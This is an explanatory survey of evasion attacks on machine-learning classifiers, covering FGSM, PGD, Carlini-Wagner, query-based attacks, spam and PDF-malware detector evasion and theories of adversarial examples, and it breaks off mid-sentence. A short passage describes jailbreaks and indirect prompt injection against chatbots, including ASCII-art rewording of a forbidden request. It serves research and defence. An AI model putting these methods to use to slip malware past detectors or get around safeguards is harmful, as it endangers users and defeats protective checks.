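# Evasion attacks on machine-learning classifiers: small input perturbations and malicious code

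## What an evasion attack is

An evasion attack makes a trained machine-learning model give a wrong answer by changing only its input, not its code or the numbers it learned in training. The change is often so slight that a person would not notice it or would not care. The usual target is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, and "malware" or "harmless" for a file. Researchers call an input altered to cause such an error an adversarial example.

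Most research on evasion attacks is about images, but in practice people worry more often about code, because classifiers are used to help decide which files a computer will run, and language models (systems that generate text) now write a lot of software.

### Classifiers, perturbations and distances

A classifier takes a list of numbers, x, as its input. For a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, x contains 784 brightness values, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. The classifier computes a score for each class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and chooses the class with the highest score. A detector with only two classes can use a single score and label the input malicious if the score is above a threshold and harmless if it is below.

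The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a second list of the same length, and submits x + δ. Suppose the true class of x is y and the classifier gets x right. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and the highest-scoring class of x + δ is not y,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The result also has to be a valid input, so no pixel may go below 0 or above 1. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates the idea with a picture of a panda: the altered copy looks identical to the human eye, yet the network no longer answers "panda".

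Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on how one measures its size, and two measures are most common. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. As an example, a made-up classifier gives a four-pixel image the score pixel 1 − pixel 2 + pixel 3 − pixel 4. It answers "A" if the score is above zero and "B" if it is below.

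| | Pixel values | L∞ distance | L2 distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Every pixel changed by 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| One pixel changed by 0.2 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Both altered images are the same L2 distance from the original, but only the one with four small changes switches the classifier's label from "A" to "B". An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.1 could make only that image of the two.

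The numbers also depend on the size of the image. Changing all 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 but an L2 distance of 2.8. A budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distance and the kind of input. The choice of distance also affects how the attack looks. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) explain that L2 and L∞ budgets tend to produce a faint blur over the whole image. The L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes, tends to produce a few heavily altered pixels that look like grains of salt and pepper.

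### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong answer the attacker wants, such as labeling a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The distinction disappears for a malware detector with two classes, since there is only one wrong answer.

An attacker may look for the smallest δ that changes the model's answer, or for the δ within a given ε that makes the model most confident in a wrong answer. Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples have to be minimal. The size of the smallest successful perturbation is a good measure of a model's sensitivity, but a real attacker who can make larger changes has no reason to stop as soon as the answer changes.

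Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's internals, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. If the outputs include scores, the attacker can tell whether a change helped even before the answer flips. If they show only the final verdict, the attacker has label-only access, which is harder to work with. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds an intermediate gray-box category, where the attacker might know the type of model but not its learned numbers. It treats white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case test and black-box attacks as the practical ones.

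Black-box attackers can train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and submit the results to the real one. This works to the extent that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example made for one model also causes another to misclassify it. Even a black-box attacker always knows something about the target. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone attacking a malware detector needs at least a rough idea of what it measures. Adding code that never executes, for example, does nothing against a detector that monitors programs as they run.

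### How researchers score attacks and defences

If a classifier labels 95 of 100 unaltered test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 95%. If an attacker then alters every image within a budget ε and the classifier still labels 35 correctly, its robust accuracy at that budget is 35%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach their stated goal, here 60 of the 95 images the classifier originally labeled correctly, or about 63%.

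Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is only an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy, because somebody may later find a better attack. Certified robustness removes that doubt for a given input by proving that no perturbation within a stated distance changes the answer. The best-known defence without such a proof is adversarial training, in which developers make adversarial examples against a model while it learns and train it on them with the correct labels.

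Testing a classifier at a single perturbation budget can also mislead. Biggio and Roli describe an experiment on the vision system of a humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 kinds of object, such as cups and detergent bottles. One version of the system rejected inputs that were too unlike its training data. This helped against small perturbations but not larger ones, and it caused some mistakes on unaltered images. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy over a range of increasing budgets.

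### Evasion and poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish evasion from poisoning by when the attack happens. Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker might control some of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. Evasion happens after deployment, when the model is fixed and an attacker who wants a wrong answer has to change the input. A backdoor attack involves both stages, because the attacker plants a trigger pattern during training and later gives the model inputs that contain it.

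The distinction between evasion and poisoning matters for code because the damage can look the same from outside, but the remedies are different. A code-suggestion model can propose insecure code because its training data was poisoned or because someone altered the input to a cleanly trained model. Checking where the training data came from may prevent poisoning, but it doesn't protect against altered inputs.

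### From spam filters to deep networks

The first systematic work on evasion attacks was on spam, in 2004. Many accounts begin with deep neural networks in 2013 or 2014, a starting point that Biggio and Roli dispute.

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who is penalized for every change. Their filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word separately. It missed 94 of 481 spam emails. When the spammer could add up to 20 well-chosen words to each email, it missed all 481. A filter that anticipated this particular spammer missed 93, but only on the generous assumption that each side knew the other's penalties and methods.

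Soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much access to a filter helps a spammer. They trained two kinds of filter on Hotmail messages that users had labelled. A spammer with no feedback, who picked words common in ordinary English and rare in spam, could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 words or fewer. A spammer who could send test messages and see whether they were blocked needed 30 words to do the same. Adding random dictionary words made the emails look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already doing it.

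These filters were linear, meaning that they add up weighted evidence, and some researchers hoped that more complicated models would be harder to evade. Biggio and Roli recall that when Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files in 2013, their most aggressive attack worked on only 0.025% of malicious samples, but it was the wrong attack to use. The same year, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) showed that an attack using the gradient, which gives the direction in which the score changes fastest, could evade nonlinear classifiers too.

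Biggio and colleagues began with handwritten digits, altering a "3" until a linear classifier read it as a "7". They then tested PDF malware detectors, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. The detectors counted how often certain structural keywords occurred in a file. Removing keywords risks breaking the file, so the attacker could only add them. With 5 to 10 additions, almost every malicious file got past the linear detector. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, because their scores were flat over wide regions, where the gradient didn't show which changes would help the attacker. When the attack also made the malicious files' features more like those of harmless files, the networks lost most of that advantage.

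Describing the PDF attack requires a distinction between feature space and problem space that is seldom needed for images. The feature space consists of the numbers a detector computes from a file, here the keyword counts. The problem space consists of the files themselves, which must still run or open after being changed. Biggio and colleagues attacked the counts and argued that building a matching PDF is easy because the format lets anyone append new objects. They conceded that going from the numbers back to a working file is much harder for other kinds of features.

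Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what deep networks learn, and searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected large alterations to the background or the object. Instead, the changes were nearly invisible. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich" although they looked unchanged. The team found a close adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They also coined the term "adversarial examples".

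Perturbations chosen to cause errors are much more effective than random noise. In one experiment on small images of handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time when the noise was so strong that the digits were hardly readable. Chosen perturbations about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. The classifier is therefore vulnerable to changes in particular directions, which random noise rarely produces, rather than to disturbance in general.

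Szegedy and colleagues also reported transfer, though the early figures were modest. Between two small networks that differed only in the size of their layers, examples made for one caused error rates of about 7% or 20% in the other, depending on which network they were made for. Random noise somewhat stronger than these perturbations caused no errors. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) shows that linear classifiers have the same problem, which readers had often taken to be specific to deep networks. Earlier spam research had already shown that linear classifiers were vulnerable.

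### Three routes to malicious code

Malicious code, or malware, is code that somebody wrote to do harm. Insecure code is code with a flaw that an attacker could exploit, whatever its author intended. Evasion could contribute to one or the other by three routes:

1. An attacker alters existing malware so that a detector passes it.
2. An attacker alters the input to a coding assistant, a language model that writes or completes programs, so that it writes insecure code for an unsuspecting developer.
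3. A user alters a request so that a model writes malware it should refuse to write. The usual measure here is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines.

Only the attack on malware detectors is evasion in NIST's sense. Vassilev and colleagues list evasion under predictive systems, such as classifiers, and list attacks on generative systems separately. They put jailbreaks, which reword a request to get a model past its restrictions, under "misuse enablement", and call planting instructions in a document that the model will read "indirect prompt injection". The separation has some merit, because a model that writes malware on request may have interpreted the request correctly, whereas AlexNet misclassified a photograph as an ostrich. But the mechanism is the same in all three attacks, since somebody changes the input to a trained model and leaves the model alone.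 Some jailbreaks even come from the same kind of gradient search that attackers use on image classifiers.

The idea of a "small" change does not carry over from images to programs and text. Pixel values have a natural distance. A brightness of 0.51 is close to 0.50, and the two look alike to a person. Programs and sentences have no such natural distance. Changing one character of a program may break it, while renaming every variable may leave its behavior unchanged. Biggio and colleagues already called the choice of distance "application specific" and thought it should reflect the attacker's effort or cost. Dalvi and colleagues tried three measures of how much a spammer had changed an email, counting added words, added letters or substituted synonyms.

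The size of a change to malware hardly matters to the person who receives the file, because almost nobody reads a program's bytes before running it. An attacker can therefore add a great deal as long as the program still does its damage. In an attack on a coding assistant, the change has to get past a developer, so "small" means something like inconspicuous. A developer might overlook an odd comment in a long file but would notice a page of gibberish.

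A jailbreak may not need to be hidden from anyone, since the person who alters the request is also the person who wants the answer. The request can become many times longer, as long as it still asks for the same thing. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a user who draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters and gets harmful information that the chatbot withholds when the word is typed normally. They put the distance in meaning between the two prompts at "precisely zero", though the strings of characters have little in common. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of research, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) also observe that attacks on language models typically aren't limited to small, bounded perturbations. Nobody has a way to convert an ε for images into a number of added bytes or reworded sentences, so a classifier's robust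 accuracy on photographs cannot show how well a malware detector or a chatbot will withstand attacks.

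## How attackers compute a small perturbation

Nearly all methods for finding adversarial images start by calculating how the classifier's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. For a linear classifier, this calculation takes one line of arithmetic.

### A linear example

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 inputs. It multiplies each one by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and answers "A" if the total is below zero and "B" if it is above. An attacker who wants the answer "B" may change each input by at most 0.01. Raising an input with a positive weight by 0.01 adds 0.001 to the score, and so does lowering an input with a negative weight. If the attacker moves all 1,000 inputs in the direction of their weight's sign, the score rises by

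1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0.

If the attacker instead chooses each direction by coin toss, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift in the score is √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03. Both perturbations have the same L∞ and L2 distances, but the one with deliberately chosen directions moves the score about 30 times as far.

The gap widens as the number of inputs grows. With n inputs, weights of average size m and a budget of ε, the chosen perturbation shifts the score by εmn, while a random one shifts it by roughly εm√n. With 100,000 inputs, fewer than a typical colour photograph has, the shifts in this example would be 100 and about 0.3, even though no input changes by more than 0.01.

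### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single list of weights that an attacker could read off, but its gradient does the same job in the neighbourhood of a given image. Developers train a network by reducing a loss, J(x, y), which is high when the network gives the correct class y a low probability. To do so they calculate how the loss changes with each of the network's parameters. The same calculation can show how the loss changes with each pixel of x, and this list of slopes is the gradient, ∇J(x, y). For a small perturbation δ,

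J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + δ · ∇J(x, y).

The right-hand side is linear in δ, with the gradient in place of the weights. The best perturbation within an L∞ budget therefore follows from the example above. The attacker moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its slope's sign:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient calculation per image. It changes a pixel with a tiny slope as much as one with a steep slope, because an L∞ budget limits each pixel's change separately. Under an L2 budget, it would be better to follow the gradient itself, which changes the influential pixels most. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a targeted version, in which the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong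 class and subtracts the signs instead of adding them.

In the best-known example, GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one FGSM step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. This ε corresponds to the smallest difference in brightness that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the perturbation's pattern of signs alone "nematode", not "gibbon", with 8.2% confidence.

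Goodfellow and colleagues also tested FGSM on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. With ε = 0.25, one neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. This ε can change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, but people can still read the digits easily because nearly every pixel in the original images is close to pure black or pure white. The researchers also tested a linear model that only had to tell a "3" from a "7". For this model, the approximation above introduces no error in the choice of direction. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

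### Projected gradient descent

FGSM uses the slopes at the original image, and they may no longer be right once the image has changed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient there and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
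3. Project the result back into the budget, by returning any pixel that has gone too far to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat the step and the projection, usually between 7 and 100 times.
5. Restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

As a formula, one round of the loop is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))),

where xₜ is the image after t steps and Π is the projection. For an L∞ budget the projection is simple. If a pixel started at 0.50 and ε is 0.03, its permitted values run from 0.47 to 0.53, so a step that takes it to 0.535 ends at 0.53. (The name says "descent" although the loss goes up. The attacker is descending on the negative of the loss.)

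Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD the usual benchmark in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark attack. But Biggio and colleagues had already alternated gradient steps with projections in their 2013 attack on PDF detectors, and Biggio and Roli list projected gradients among the ideas that deep-network researchers rediscovered.

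In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) use a small teaching experiment to show how much the extra steps can matter. They trained a small network on MNIST and ran both attacks on it at a range of perturbation budgets.

| Budget ε | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 98.6% | 95.0% | 84.6% | 60.2% | 27.9% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps | 98.6% | 93.9% | 75.1% | 32.5% | 6.0% | 0.4% |

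At small budgets the two attacks perform almost equally well, presumably because the slopes hardly change over such short distances. The difference is largest at medium budgets. The PGD figures at the largest budgets could probably have been even lower, because 20 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel at most 0.2 from its random starting value.

An attacker who follows the gradient to increase the classifier's loss may stop at a minor peak and miss a much higher one. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, often nearly at right angles to one another, but their final losses were all similar. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does. They acknowledged that their runs could have missed an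 isolated, much higher peak.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD takes a budget and looks for the most damaging image within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. The L2 version of their attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ).

The first term is the squared size of the perturbation. The second measures how far the network still is from giving the target answer t:

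f(x′) = max(highest score of any other class − score of t, −κ).

These are the network's raw scores, before it converts them into probabilities. If the leading class has a score of 12 and the target has 9, then f is 3. As the gap closes, f falls to zero. With κ = 0 it goes no lower, so the attacker can then reduce the total only by making the perturbation smaller. With κ = 5 the attacker would keep going until the target was 5 points ahead, which produces a more confident error but requires a larger change.

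The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to misclassification relative to keeping the perturbation small. The attack fails if c is too small, because the image barely changes, and makes a larger perturbation than necessary if c is too large. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but the perturbations got larger as c grew. They therefore search for the smallest c that succeeds, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each round.

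Szegedy and colleagues used the same kind of trade-off in 2013, but with the ordinary training loss in place of f. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f, and the training loss did worst. The best candidate found perturbations about a third as large as those found with the training loss. They attribute this to the shape of the training loss, which is almost flat around an image that the network classifies confidently and very steep near the point where the classification changes. In one measurement, the slope increased about 500,000-fold between the two. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near that point, where the distance term has little effect. Raw scores change much more evenly.

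Carlini and Wagner's attack has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so it searches over a new variable w and sets each pixel to ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies in that range for any w. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so rounding can erase a very small perturbation. Carlini and Wagner therefore round the finished image and, if rounding has made the attack fail, change one pixel at a time to restore it.

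"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested its attacks on Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, with target classes chosen at random. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) produced the target label for 2% of images, an iterated version of FGSM for 99%, and the paper's own attacks for 100%. Changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, an invisible difference, was enough to force any label. The attacks are typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ methods, but no run took more than a few minutes.

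### Attacks without gradients

The methods described so far require white-box access, since the attacker has to calculate gradients inside the network. An attacker who can see only the scores can estimate the gradients by submitting the image twice, once with one pixel slightly brighter and once with the same pixel slightly darker. The difference between the two scores gives the slope for that pixel. But Inception v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 inputs, so estimating the full gradient for a single step would take more than half a million queries.

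*ZOO* (2017) made the approach workable by updating a few coordinates at a time, searching over a coarser version of the image first and concentrating on the pixels that matter most. It was almost as successful as the Carlini-Wagner attack and worked on Inception v3. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not estimate slopes at all. It changes a square patch at a random position, checks the score, keeps the change if it helped, and tries another patch. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it used roughly a third to a half as many queries as the best recent competitor. It also beat attacks with full access to the gradient on some standard benchmarks, partly because some defences make the gradient useless without making the model any more robust.

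An attacker who can see only the model's labels has no scores to compare, so they start from an image the model already misclassifies and move it toward the original. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which makes small random moves along the border between right and wrong answers, rejects any that lead back to the right answer, and gradually gets closer to the original image.

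*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) uses the queries more carefully. According to *Back in Black* (2021), it begins by adding random noise to the original until the label changes. The attacker then searches between the noisy image and the original, repeatedly halving the interval, to find a point almost exactly on the border. Ten halvings locate the border to within a thousandth of the starting distance. The attacker next submits many slightly different images around that point and notes which side of the border each falls on. Averaging the directions that led to wrong answers, and subtracting those that led to right ones, gives an estimate of the gradient's direction. The attacker takes a step in that direction, searches back to the border, and repeats the process.

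Even the halving may be more precise than necessary. Suppose one direction of change fools the model at a distance of 3 and another only at a distance of 5. An attacker who tries both at a distance of 4 sees only the first succeed, and can discard the second without learning either number. *ADBA* (2024) builds an attack on this observation and reports higher success rates with a limited number of queries on six image classifiers.

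An attacker can also avoid most of the queries by training a substitute classifier and relying on transfer. In the PDF experiments by Biggio and colleagues, the attacker collected 100 files, a fifth as many as the detector's developers had used for training, and used the detector to label them. Attacks computed on a substitute trained with those labels succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge of the detector. The attacker did know which keywords the detector counted and what type of classifier it was.

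The success of a transferred attack can depend heavily on the substitute. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network that they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and a seven-step PGD attack with full access to the network reduced that to 50.0%. The same attack, computed on a separately trained copy and transferred to the original, reduced accuracy to 64.2%. When the substitute was a copy trained without adversarial examples, accuracy fell only to 86.0%. Attackers can make transfer more likely by finding perturbations that the substitute misclassifies with more confidence, which is one use of κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

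### One perturbation for many images

The attacks above compute a new perturbation for every image, so the attacker must have the image first. *Radio Signal Classification by Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning* (2023) points out that this is often impractical. A universal perturbation is a single δ that causes errors on most inputs. One way to find it is to run PGD on the average loss over many images instead of the loss on one, and *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) suggests using a fresh random sample of images at each step to save time. Another is to compute separate perturbations for many images and extract the direction they have most in common. According to *Deep Bayesian Image Set Classification* (2021), universal perturbations that researchers made from a small sample of images also worked on other images and on several network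 designs.

### Why text is harder

A gradient step on an image produces another image, but the same step doesn't work on text because there are no characters between "o" and "0". Language models turn each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, and an attacker with white-box access can compute gradients for those numbers. But a small move away from the numbers for "winner" almost never lands on the numbers for another word. The attacker therefore has to choose among whole substitutions, using the gradient to identify promising ones. For discrete inputs in general, Biggio and colleagues proposed choosing the permitted neighbour whose change best matches the direction of the gradient. HotFlip, a later attack that Hummel and colleagues describe, uses gradients to choose which characters and words to swap.

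The altered text also has to keep its meaning. Changing every pixel by 0.01 leaves a picture of a panda looking like a panda, but replacing one word can turn an offer into a refusal. Getting a message past the filter doesn't help a spammer if the message no longer tells people where to claim their prize.

Hummel and colleagues also trained a spam classifier on a public collection of 5,574 text messages, starting from DistilBERT, a small language model. Its accuracy was 98.75%, about the same as that of their digit network. They then took a few spam messages and, in each one, replaced some letters with digits, as in "netw0rk cust0mer", added stray spaces, and finally appended a polite phrase such as "Thanks for your time." The classifier still caught every spam message it had detected before the changes, and for most of the messages the estimated probability of spam hardly moved. It had missed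 one spam message in its original form, but after the letter substitutions it was almost certain that the message was spam.

The image and text results are not comparable, so they don't show that text classifiers are tougher than image classifiers. The attack on the digit network calculated the best direction to change every pixel of every image, while the spam classifier was tested on a handful of messages with a fixed list of edits that nobody had optimised against it. The closer equivalent for images would be random noise, which does little to image classifiers either. Hummel and colleagues deliberately kept the text attack mild for ethical reasons and call it a test of sensitivity. They also cite work by Jin and colleagues in which carefully designed edits did fool similar language models.

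### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack shows that the classifier can be fooled on that input, because anyone can submit the altered image and see the wrong answer. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the classifier is robust on that input, since it shows only that one search, with certain settings and a certain budget, found nothing.

Simple logic sometimes shows that an attack failed to find perturbations that must exist. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. That accuracy is impossible against a competent attacker, but the paper had tested only FGSM.

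Defensive distillation, a training method from 2015, appeared to reduce the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner explained why in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). The method made the network's raw scores about 100 times larger, so the probabilities came out as almost exactly 0 or 1 and the gradient was so small that the computer rounded it to zero. Attacks that used the gradient then had no direction to follow, although adversarial examples were as close to the original images as before. When Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down and made two other minor changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images.

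Even with a sound attack, the measured accuracy depends on how many steps and starting points the attack uses. Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy for their adversarially trained MNIST network under 40 steps of PGD from one starting point. With 100 steps and 20 starting points, the same network's accuracy fell to 89.3% at the same perturbation budget.

Watching the attack as it runs might reveal more, for instance whether the loss rises smoothly and levels off. Durgule (2026) tried this in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* on three copies of a small network that sorts pictures of clothing. One copy had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

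| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The loss curves of the two adversarially trained networks looked similar, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, even though their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 60 percentage points apart. Durgule concludes that the shape of the curve is a poor guide to robustness. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two networks were about equally robust. The results show more clearly that an attack's failure at one budget can be almost no guide to whether it will fail at the next.

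Durgule also measured how far the gradient's direction changed from one step to the next. On a scale where 1 means no change, the network trained at 0.1 averaged 0.76 at the first step and the one trained at 0.2 only 0.20. The network with the steadier gradient was the one that collapsed at the larger budget, although an erratic gradient might suggest that the attack is struggling and the network's robustness is an illusion. The experiment covers one small network design and one set of images. Its 68.24% comes from an attack with 20 steps and three starting points. Durgule suggests checking such results with AutoAttack, a set of several different attacks, which could lower the figure.

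## Why small perturbations change a classifier's answer

A good classifier labels about 95% of new photographs correctly, but for almost every one of those photographs there is a nearly identical image that it puts in a different class. Researchers have proposed several explanations but have not agreed on one.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that misclassified images lie in tiny pockets throughout the space of images, much as the rational numbers lie among the real numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the idea with a classifier that tells positive from negative numbers but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier would pass any random test, even though every number has numbers it gets wrong arbitrarily close by. Tanay and Griffin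 object that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule.

### Near-linear behaviour

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* offered a simpler explanation, that deep networks behave too much like linear classifiers. As in the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, many tiny changes in well-chosen directions can add up to a large change in a linear score. Engineers build deep networks mostly from linear or nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. The main evidence was the success of FGSM, which treats the network as if it were linear.

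Tanay and Griffin found several problems with the argument that small perturbations work because their effect grows with the number of inputs. The effect does grow, but so can the ordinary signal in the image, and if both grow at the same rate, a large image is no easier to attack than a small one. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of inputs by about 50, and trained a linear classifier on each version to tell a "3" from a "7". Getting 99% of the digits misclassified took an L2 distance of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

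They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise, so to change its answer an attacker has to turn the black or white half grey, which anyone can see. This problem has 10,000 inputs and a linear classifier, so many inputs and linearity can't be enough to produce adversarial examples.

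Tanay and Griffin attribute this sensitivity to the angle of the boundary between classes rather than to linearity. Suppose every training image has two values. The first is −1 or +1, depending on the class, and the second is always 0. The boundary where the first value is zero separates the classes and is 1 away from every image. A tilted boundary, where the first value plus ten times the second is zero, separates them just as well but is about 0.1 away. Because the second value never varies in the training images, the tilt doesn't affect ordinary accuracy figures. Tanay and Griffin attribute the worst cases to overfitting, in which the classifier fits accidents of its training data.

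Later experiments on deep networks gave more direct evidence against the linear explanation. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues measured how sharply the loss curves around an image before and after extra training on adversarial examples. The training made the loss much more linear. Before it, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255 was 38.0% under one-step FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. The extra steps would have made little difference if the loss had been close to linear. After the training, accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

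The team then trained a network with a penalty on curvature instead of adversarial examples. Its robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 36.3%, compared with 0.0% after ordinary training and 43.7% after adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.2%.

Curvature helps the attacker because the loss can rise faster than its initial slope suggests. Suppose the loss has to rise by 1 to change the answer, and its slope at the image is 1. If the loss is a straight line, the attacker has to move a distance of 1. With a curvature of 4, the loss rises by r + 2r² over a distance r, so the attacker has to move only 0.5. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) trained networks to be more linear around each image and reported the best robustness of its time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

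A linear classifier is fragile because its output has a steep slope in directions that people don't notice. Near-linearity explains why an attack that takes little compute, such as FGSM, works as well as it does, but not where those steep slopes come from.

### High-dimensional geometry

According to a second group of arguments, small perturbations work because inputs have many dimensions, whatever the classifier. A simple example with coin tosses shows how this could happen. A classifier labels sequences of 10,000 tosses "A" if at least half are heads and "B" otherwise. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so for about two-thirds of sequences an attacker can change the answer by turning over roughly 50 coins or fewer, at most about 0.5% of the input. A cleverer classifier would not help, because any division of the sequences into two equal halves leaves at least about as many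 of them this close to the boundary. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

The argument depends on how the inputs are distributed. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, unlike coin tosses, which are independent, so photographs occupy a tiny and very uneven part of the space of possible images. A classifier might keep its boundaries away from that part. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) accept that there may be fundamental limits of this kind for standard image collections. But they point out that the argument cannot fully account for the reasonably robust classifiers that researchers have trained on those collections. People also recognise the perturbed photographs without difficulty, so there is at least one robust way to classify them.

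*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves a result that needs almost no assumptions about the images but strong ones about the network. It concerns convolutional networks, the usual design for images, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. The theorem is that if one fills such a network with random weights and picks an input, then with a probability of at least 95% a single gradient step changes the network's answer. For typical inputs, the L2 length of the step is of the order of

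‖x‖ / √d,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d is the number of values in it. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the step is a fixed multiple of about 1/388 of the length of the photograph. The multiple depends on the network's design but not on the size of the image. Up to that multiple, no smaller perturbation would generally work.

The network in the theorem has two classes and chooses between them by whether its output is above or below zero. With high probability, the following three things hold for some constants a and C:

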